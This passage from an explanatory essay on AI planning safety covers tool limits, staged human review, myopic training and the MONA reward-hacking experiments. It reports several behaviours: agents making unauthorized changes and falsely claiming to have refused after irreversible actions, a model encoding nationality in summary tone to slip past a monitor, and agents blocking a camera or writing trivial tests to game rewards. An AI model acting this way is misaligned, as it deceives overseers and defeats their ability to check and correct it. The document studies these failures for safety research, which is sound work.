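Designers can also limit the tools a planner may use. A program that can only adjust existing valves can't build a dam or hire a contractor, whatever its objective. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a system that grants each action only the access it needs. It also notes that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools, lets providers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but that the labels are advisory. When Waghmare and Sufi converted such labels into reversibility ratings, these differed from their own draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools.

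Restricting which tools the program can use doesn't remove the need to predict effects if the permitted tools are powerful. The valves may control the coastal wells, and a limit on each withdrawal doesn't limit the total if the program can make a thousand withdrawals. A yearly cap on pumping would work better, but to set it, the city needs to know roughly how much pumping the aquifer can sustain.

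### Review before each stage

A third option is to divide the plan into stages and have people approve each one. The reservoir plan could begin with buying land, which the city can resell, and drilling test holes. The council would then decide whether to pour concrete. If five reviews each delayed the reservoir by a year, the city would lose five years of benefits at 12 million a year. The plan's value up to 2076 would fall from 400 million to 340 million, still far above the 60 million from the wells.

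Reviews are more burdensome when an agent takes many small actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of eleven language models on office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent made a change the user hadn't authorized, such as forwarding one of two similar messages without asking which the user meant. For three of the models, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced such changes by 52 to 71 percent, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

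Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rules would have stopped the agent for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or changes data, would have stopped it almost as often. With that many requests, reviewers may start approving them without reading them.

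The reviewers also need an independent record of what the agent did. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), some agents carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

Even a careful review can come too early to find delayed harm. If the city starts pumping in 2027 and seawater reaches its wells in 2032, the well-water tests at every annual review up to 2030 will find nothing wrong. Monitoring wells closer to the coast could give an earlier warning, but the city will know to drill them only if someone foresees the seawater.

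## Is the danger in the plan or in the planner?

If a city reviews its water plan before building anything, the planning program is only an adviser, and people decide what to build. Researchers disagree about how much safety this provides because they disagree about what makes a far-reaching plan dangerous. Some argue that the danger comes from the difficulty of the task, so almost any plan that could accomplish something extremely hard is dangerous to carry out. Others say the danger depends on how the planner chooses among the plans that would work. Still others think a system with purely short-term motives could safely give long-range advice.

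### A path through time

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a system that makes much better plans than any person but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select those plans. He argued that if a superintelligence designs microscopic machines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email.

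Ngo compared the planner to the visual cortex, which recognizes objects without searching for a way to reach a goal. Perhaps a planning system could likewise produce plans without selecting them for their consequences. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path through time that leads to some outcomes and not others, whatever produced it. He imagined a faulty time machine, with no mind, that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If killing the operators leads to more paperclips, the machine may emit something that kills them. A limit on planning computation wouldn't restrict this machine, since it doesn't examine any plans.

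Ngo then proposed a planner for hypothetical problems. Given a situation and a goal, it returns a plan that would work in that situation, without trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training would produce one, because a system can do well on hypothetical problems without its goals being limited to them. A plan that would kill or manipulate its readers in the hypothetical situation might do the same to its real readers. And someone could enter the real world as the hypothetical situation, which would make the planner very dangerous without any internal change.

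Ngo also suggested allowing only a short, high-level description of the plan, which would leave less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in how hard the system has to work to find the plan. A program can safely print "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but that doesn't help anyone. If a short plan would work and nobody had thought of it, the planner must have worked through a great deal of complicated detail to find it, however few words it printed.

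Ngo still thought that training could influence how a planner works. He asked whether a system might spend 99 percent of its time on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs microscopic machines and spends 1 percent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. The share would have to be so small that the system never finishes the thought. (In the city's one-hour run, 1 percent is 36 seconds, enough for 36 million evaluations.)

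They also disagreed about which abilities come together. As in *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky argued that single abilities are hard to leave out. For example, the first system training finds that can drive red cars well will probably be able to drive blue ones too. Ngo proposed looking at how much extra reward an engineering system would gain by modelling people, compared with getting better at engineering. If the gain is small, training does little to push the system to learn about people. Yudkowsky replied that humans developed nuclear power even though it had never helped their ancestors survive. Their ancestors gained from chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the abilities this produced turned out to be general.

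Yudkowsky limited his claim to what happens by default. He thought it plausible that people could build a superhuman theorem prover that isn't an agent, and he agreed that existing systems beat people at many tasks without being able to attempt a takeover. Ngo expected the same to hold for much harder tasks, partly because evolution shaped human brains for seeking power far more than for science. He saw some evidence for this in GPT-3, which could reason a little but hardly acted as an agent. That evidence is weaker now that developers routinely run language models as agents. But acting as an agent when given a goal and a scaffold is different from having long-term goals of one's own, so the question about motives is still open.

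### Random plans that succeed

In 2023, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, expressed a similar view as a claim about probability. He considered a plan drawn at random, weighted by length, from all possible plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. He claimed that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. He thought exceptions were a small minority, and he located the danger "in the task itself" rather than in some feature of the agent.

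In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post written as a paraphrased dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, the character John argues that of all possible plans for curing cancer, most of those that might work would involve acquiring resources. He adds that most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to human values, because those values take a lot of information to specify. For example, if a plan had to get thirty independent yes-or-no details right to be acceptable, a plan chosen without regard to them would get them all right about once in a billion times.

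A commenter on the post, evidently Ngo, tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with tasks such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, because existing programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. The commenter was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure in every case, so it can't show whether it holds for curing cancer.

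One commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo apparently responded that this made sense, but that it didn't explain why danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. In another reply, a commenter objected that even chess is an unsafe task to give an arbitrarily powerful system, which might drug its grandmaster opponent. This commenter was more interested in the first AI that can do a given task, because people could use that one and never build the arbitrarily powerful version. That seems the right AI to ask about when deciding what to build, but nobody in the discussion had a way to measure where danger begins.

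### Which of the successful plans?

Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, disputes the idea that the danger lies in the plans. Reality determines which plans would work and how good the safe ones are, but the planner still has to choose a plan. Any claim that successful plans are usually dangerous depends on how one samples them, and weighting them by length already assumes something about the planner. A system averse to lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people, even if both have the same options.

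The risk of catastrophe can depend heavily on how a planner chooses, even when the list of possible plans stays the same. Suppose 1,000 plans would end water shortages across a continent, and 990 of them are catastrophic. A planner that picks one at random causes a catastrophe 99 percent of the time. If the planner is instead 1,000 times as likely to produce each safe plan as each catastrophic one, the risk falls to about 9 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent would take a factor of nearly 10,000.

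Turner distinguishes Bensinger's claim, which is about most *plans* that achieve a single hard goal, from the claim in the power-seeking theorems, which is about what most *goals* would lead an agent to do. He uses the term "alignment tax" for the probability of success that a planner gives up by restricting itself to safe plans. In the example of the city's reservoir, plan A succeeds with probability 0.950 and the aquifer-destroying plan B with 0.951, so the tax is 0.001. The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether a planner accepts the lower chance of success depends on the planner. The danger would lie in the task if no safe plan could succeed, whereas any danger would come from the planner if safe plans were easy to find.

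Turner allows for a weaker conjecture, that training a system hard for success will by default produce one that picks dangerous plans, largely because dangerous plans are so numerous. He does not claim that advanced AI will choose safely.

One commenter defended the original wording with an example from physics. When an open sliding door connects two containers of gas, nearly every arrangement of the particles is close to an even split. This is a good first explanation of why nobody will close the door with more than 55 percent of the particles on one side, although a device that tracked every particle could do it in principle. Counting plans might explain AI failures equally well if steering a planner towards safe plans is about as hard as building that device, though the commenter didn't claim that it is. Turner answered that it would still be wrong to blame the set of plans rather than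 the method of generating them.

The two sides disagree mainly about how hard it is to depart from the default. Language models offer some support to Turner, because they base their plans on what people have written, which is very different from random text. But nobody has written a successful plan for a goal that nobody knows how to achieve. A planner would have to select much more strongly to find one, and the best-of-n bound weakens as selection gets stronger.

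### A billion dollars by the end of next year

Carlsmith accepts that some useful tasks are long-term and beyond human ability, but doubts that they require an AI with long-term goals. In his example, you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for each next step as events unfold. The AI can find good steps, but it cares only about the reward you give it for the step it has just proposed, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward.

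If you can recognize good, legal and ethical steps, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to propose them. You may then reach the billion dollars without using a system that has that goal. The AI is myopic, although its plan has a long consequence horizon. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such an AI as a succession of separate agents, each working for a very short time.

He grants several worries about this approach. The most important tasks may be too hard for people even to supervise, and developers may be unable to give a system purely short-term goals. Someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term optimizer, and developers who train for long-term goals directly may get better results. He still thinks the approach is quite a bit safer than building an AI with a long-term goal. He adds that much useful safety research, such as finding bugs in code, running short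 experiments and testing other systems for weaknesses, needs no long-term goals.

### Hubinger's myopic optimizers

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, defended a similar idea in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views. He agreed that preventing a catastrophe probably requires far-reaching plans, but argued that a myopic system could find them by reasoning about the distant future with deduction, prediction and search, as any other system would. He thought the key to safety was that such a system would have no reason to deceive anyone.

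One of Hubinger's examples is a system that tries only to give the answer HCH would give. HCH is an imaginary procedure in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. It is far too inefficient to run, so a system would have to imitate it. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but not capable enough, so he suggested stronger objectives. One has the system output the hypothesis with the highest product of two numbers, the probability HCH would give the hypothesis before seeing the data and the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 would score 0.05 and be chosen over one with 0.4 and 0.1, which would score 0.04.

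An imitator might seek more computers to imitate more accurately. Hubinger's answer was to define the objective over the system's own outputs rather than states of the world, so that an output would not score higher for helping the system get more computers. This works only if how the system defines its output stays the same whatever else it learns, and Hubinger acknowledged that the approach also needs the right kind of decision theory.

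Several participants objected on Yudkowsky's behalf, and most said they were describing their own understanding of his views. One guessed that he believed in a kind of conservation law, under which something must have reasoned about the far future if an AI's plans reliably bring about chosen results there. On this view, when a myopic system imitates HCH, the long-range reasoning and its danger have only moved into HCH.

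Another participant, who did not necessarily endorse the argument, put it as a dilemma. If the process the system imitates would sometimes deceive people, an accurate imitation will too, but an imitation too rough to reproduce the deception has probably also lost the ability to plan. Hubinger replied that the solution is to imitate only something that wouldn't deceive anyone.

A third participant imagined copying the brain of Bob, a clever man whom everyone trusts, and running the copy a million times faster than normal for a year to work out how to prevent a catastrophe. The plan depends on finding a Bob whom people trust enough. A reply, phrased as Yudkowsky's counterargument, was that real copies would be imperfect and would kill people if they did vast amounts of work. A copy that made a dangerous mistake once in a million decisions would make about a thousand such mistakes in a billion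 decisions. Hubinger agreed that this was a fair criticism of simple imitation, because training might produce a system that happens to behave like Bob but has some other goal.

A person or system does have to do the long-range reasoning, as the objection holds, and Hubinger never denied this. But the objection doesn't show that a system that can reason about the distant future must also have goals about it. Whether a system has the ability without the goals depends on what training produces.

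### Rewarding steps before their results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested part of this idea in *MONA* (2025). They studied *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. They were concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early step earns little by itself but prepares for a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize the discounted sum of present and future rewards. In the new method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, the system learns to maximize only

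r_i + A_i

where r_i is the immediate reward and A_i is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step leads to. The system can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not any later state or reward.

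In the first of three tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned its first reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and its second for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so that poor code could pass. With MONA it earned less reward during training, but its code did better on a set of high-quality hidden tests. The rewards at each step were the same in both cases. (The researchers first had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was already too good for training to make much difference.)

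In the second test, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only its summary. The researchers invented data in which nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income as very low. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. With MONA, changing the nationality had almost no effect on the decisions, and the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

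In the third test, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and earn 2 points instead of 1. The agent loses 0.01 points per step, so the second box makes up for as many as 100 extra steps, twice the length of the longest episode. But blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who expects the agent to push in one box has no reason to approve of it.

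*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for this test from data DeepMind released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

### What the approval depends on

These results depend on how the overseer forms the judgement. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model went on to make the decision. The hidden signals returned, because summaries with the right tone led the copy to better decisions and so earned more approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank several kinds of approval, from the safest to the least safe:

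| What approval depends on | Effect on the system's incentives |
|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally | The system learns only steps that the overseer could build on |
| The overseer's guess at how useful the step is | It can learn plans the overseer couldn't make but can appreciate |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and say nothing about the hack |
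| The result when the overseer finishes the task | The system can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The result when the AI finishes the task in a simulation | Almost the same as in ordinary training |
| The real result | The same as in ordinary training |

An overseer who wants better forecasts therefore has a reason to move down the table, towards real results, but each move loses some of the protection. The real result of a fifty-year water plan isn't available in time, so the city could use only approval based on predictions.

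Heath tried an overseer that needed less computation on the grid. Two small models learned to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour, and the agent's reward was the probability of intended behaviour minus the probability of hacking. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time and mostly failed at the task. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible, since the run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million. An agent that hardly ever succeeds has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

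### Can people recognize a plan they could not invent?

Carlsmith's example works only if people can check the plan. In some areas this is easy. A beginner who couldn't find a forced checkmate in five moves can still check one on a board, given enough time. A business strategy or a water plan is harder to check, because its results depend on how people and aquifers respond over many years.

When good plans are rare, a reviewer also has to reject bad ones very reliably. Suppose one plan in a hundred is good, and the reviewer approves every good plan and 5 percent of the bad ones. Only about one approved plan in six is then good. To raise this to nine in ten, the reviewer would have to approve only about one in a thousand of the bad plans. A system that learns from the reviewer's approvals will learn to produce bad plans as well as good ones.

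Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed this problem, and Yudkowsky noted that a system selected for producing plans that people approve of is still steering towards an outcome, their approval. Carlsmith expects such failures to be milder. He argues that if a short-sighted AI fools its supervisor, the result is a plan that looks good but doesn't work, not a plan for taking over the world. He seems right about what the AI aims at, but as with BoMAI, a plan that only looks good can still do lasting damage.

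In the loan test, the second model read every summary and found almost nothing to penalize, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1, even though nationality was deciding the outcomes. The researchers exposed this by rerunning applications with a different nationality. Reading the summaries failed because training had rewarded the system for the later decision. With MONA, there was no hidden signal to find. These results are some evidence that a reviewer's success may depend less on skill than on whether training has rewarded the system for hiding something from them.

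Approval doesn't have to be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's judgements on the grid, the agent needed to optimize over more steps to do well, but even with large errors they found a number of steps at which it succeeded without cheating. But random errors are easier to tolerate than a reviewer's consistent blind spot. The researchers also knew the right behaviour in all three tests, so the tests don't show whether people can judge a plan that is beyond their understanding.

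People clearly can't always recognize a good plan in advance. In 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because nobody would have approved it in advance. They accept this tradeoff. Limiting a system to plans people can follow rules out both the harmful and the excellent plans that they can't.

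### Can training produce short-term motives?

MONA removes a reason for a system to learn long-term schemes, but it doesn't guarantee that the system has no long-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model may pursue multi-step hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged, if its developers have given it a "character" inclined to do so. They also observe that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though their basic training only has them predict the next token. A short-term training signal can thus produce behaviour that stays coherent over a long text.

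Yudkowsky bases his doubt on evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it did not produce people who aim to leave as many as possible. If training works the same way, a system rewarded only for its next step might end up with a goal that is only correlated with good next steps, and that goal could extend years ahead. Ngo thought the comparison was weaker than it looks, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at, whereas an AI could understand what its trainers want, such as obedience.

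None of the MONA experiments can show which view is right. The researchers measured how the systems behaved in their training environments, where a system with a longer-term goal could behave just as well. The experiments do clearly show the opposite risk, because ordinary training over just two steps taught a language model to hide information from a monitor without anyone suggesting it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used hidden signals.

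Developers also have reasons not to train for short-term reward. Carlsmith expects companies to want AI that works towards goals such as a year's profits. MONA gives up measured reward by design. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed it, advised against using it on the systems of the time because reward hacking in those systems was still easy enough to detect and correct.

### How close is a written plan to an executed one?

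Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversations, expected readers to object that a planner that only describes what would work isn't carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a difference, but said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from carrying out its plans. Veedrac's story makes the same point, and scaffolds now supply that command.

Carlsmith replies that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, including an AI with entirely good goals. A system that could be used dangerously doesn't necessarily raise all the same problems as one already pursuing dangerous ends. Someone still has to give the command to carry out the written plan, and people can guard against that with passwords, permissions and laws. Those safeguards don't work in the same way against a planner that would give the command itself.

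The distance also depends on the plan. A reservoir takes eight years and needs surveyors, engineers, contractors and a council, any of whom may notice that something is wrong. A DNA sequence takes one email to send, and the person who retypes it can't tell what it will do. Yudkowsky's example is therefore much stronger for plans that are quick to carry out and hard to understand than for plans like the city's.

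For the same reason, the size of each step matters in training. MONA does not protect against a trick contained in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps smaller than the smallest one that could do unacceptable damage. A fifty-year plan delivered as one document is a single step. Yearly reviews would make the steps smaller, but the council would still need to judge for itself how the decisions for 2027 will affect the supply in 2076 before approving them.
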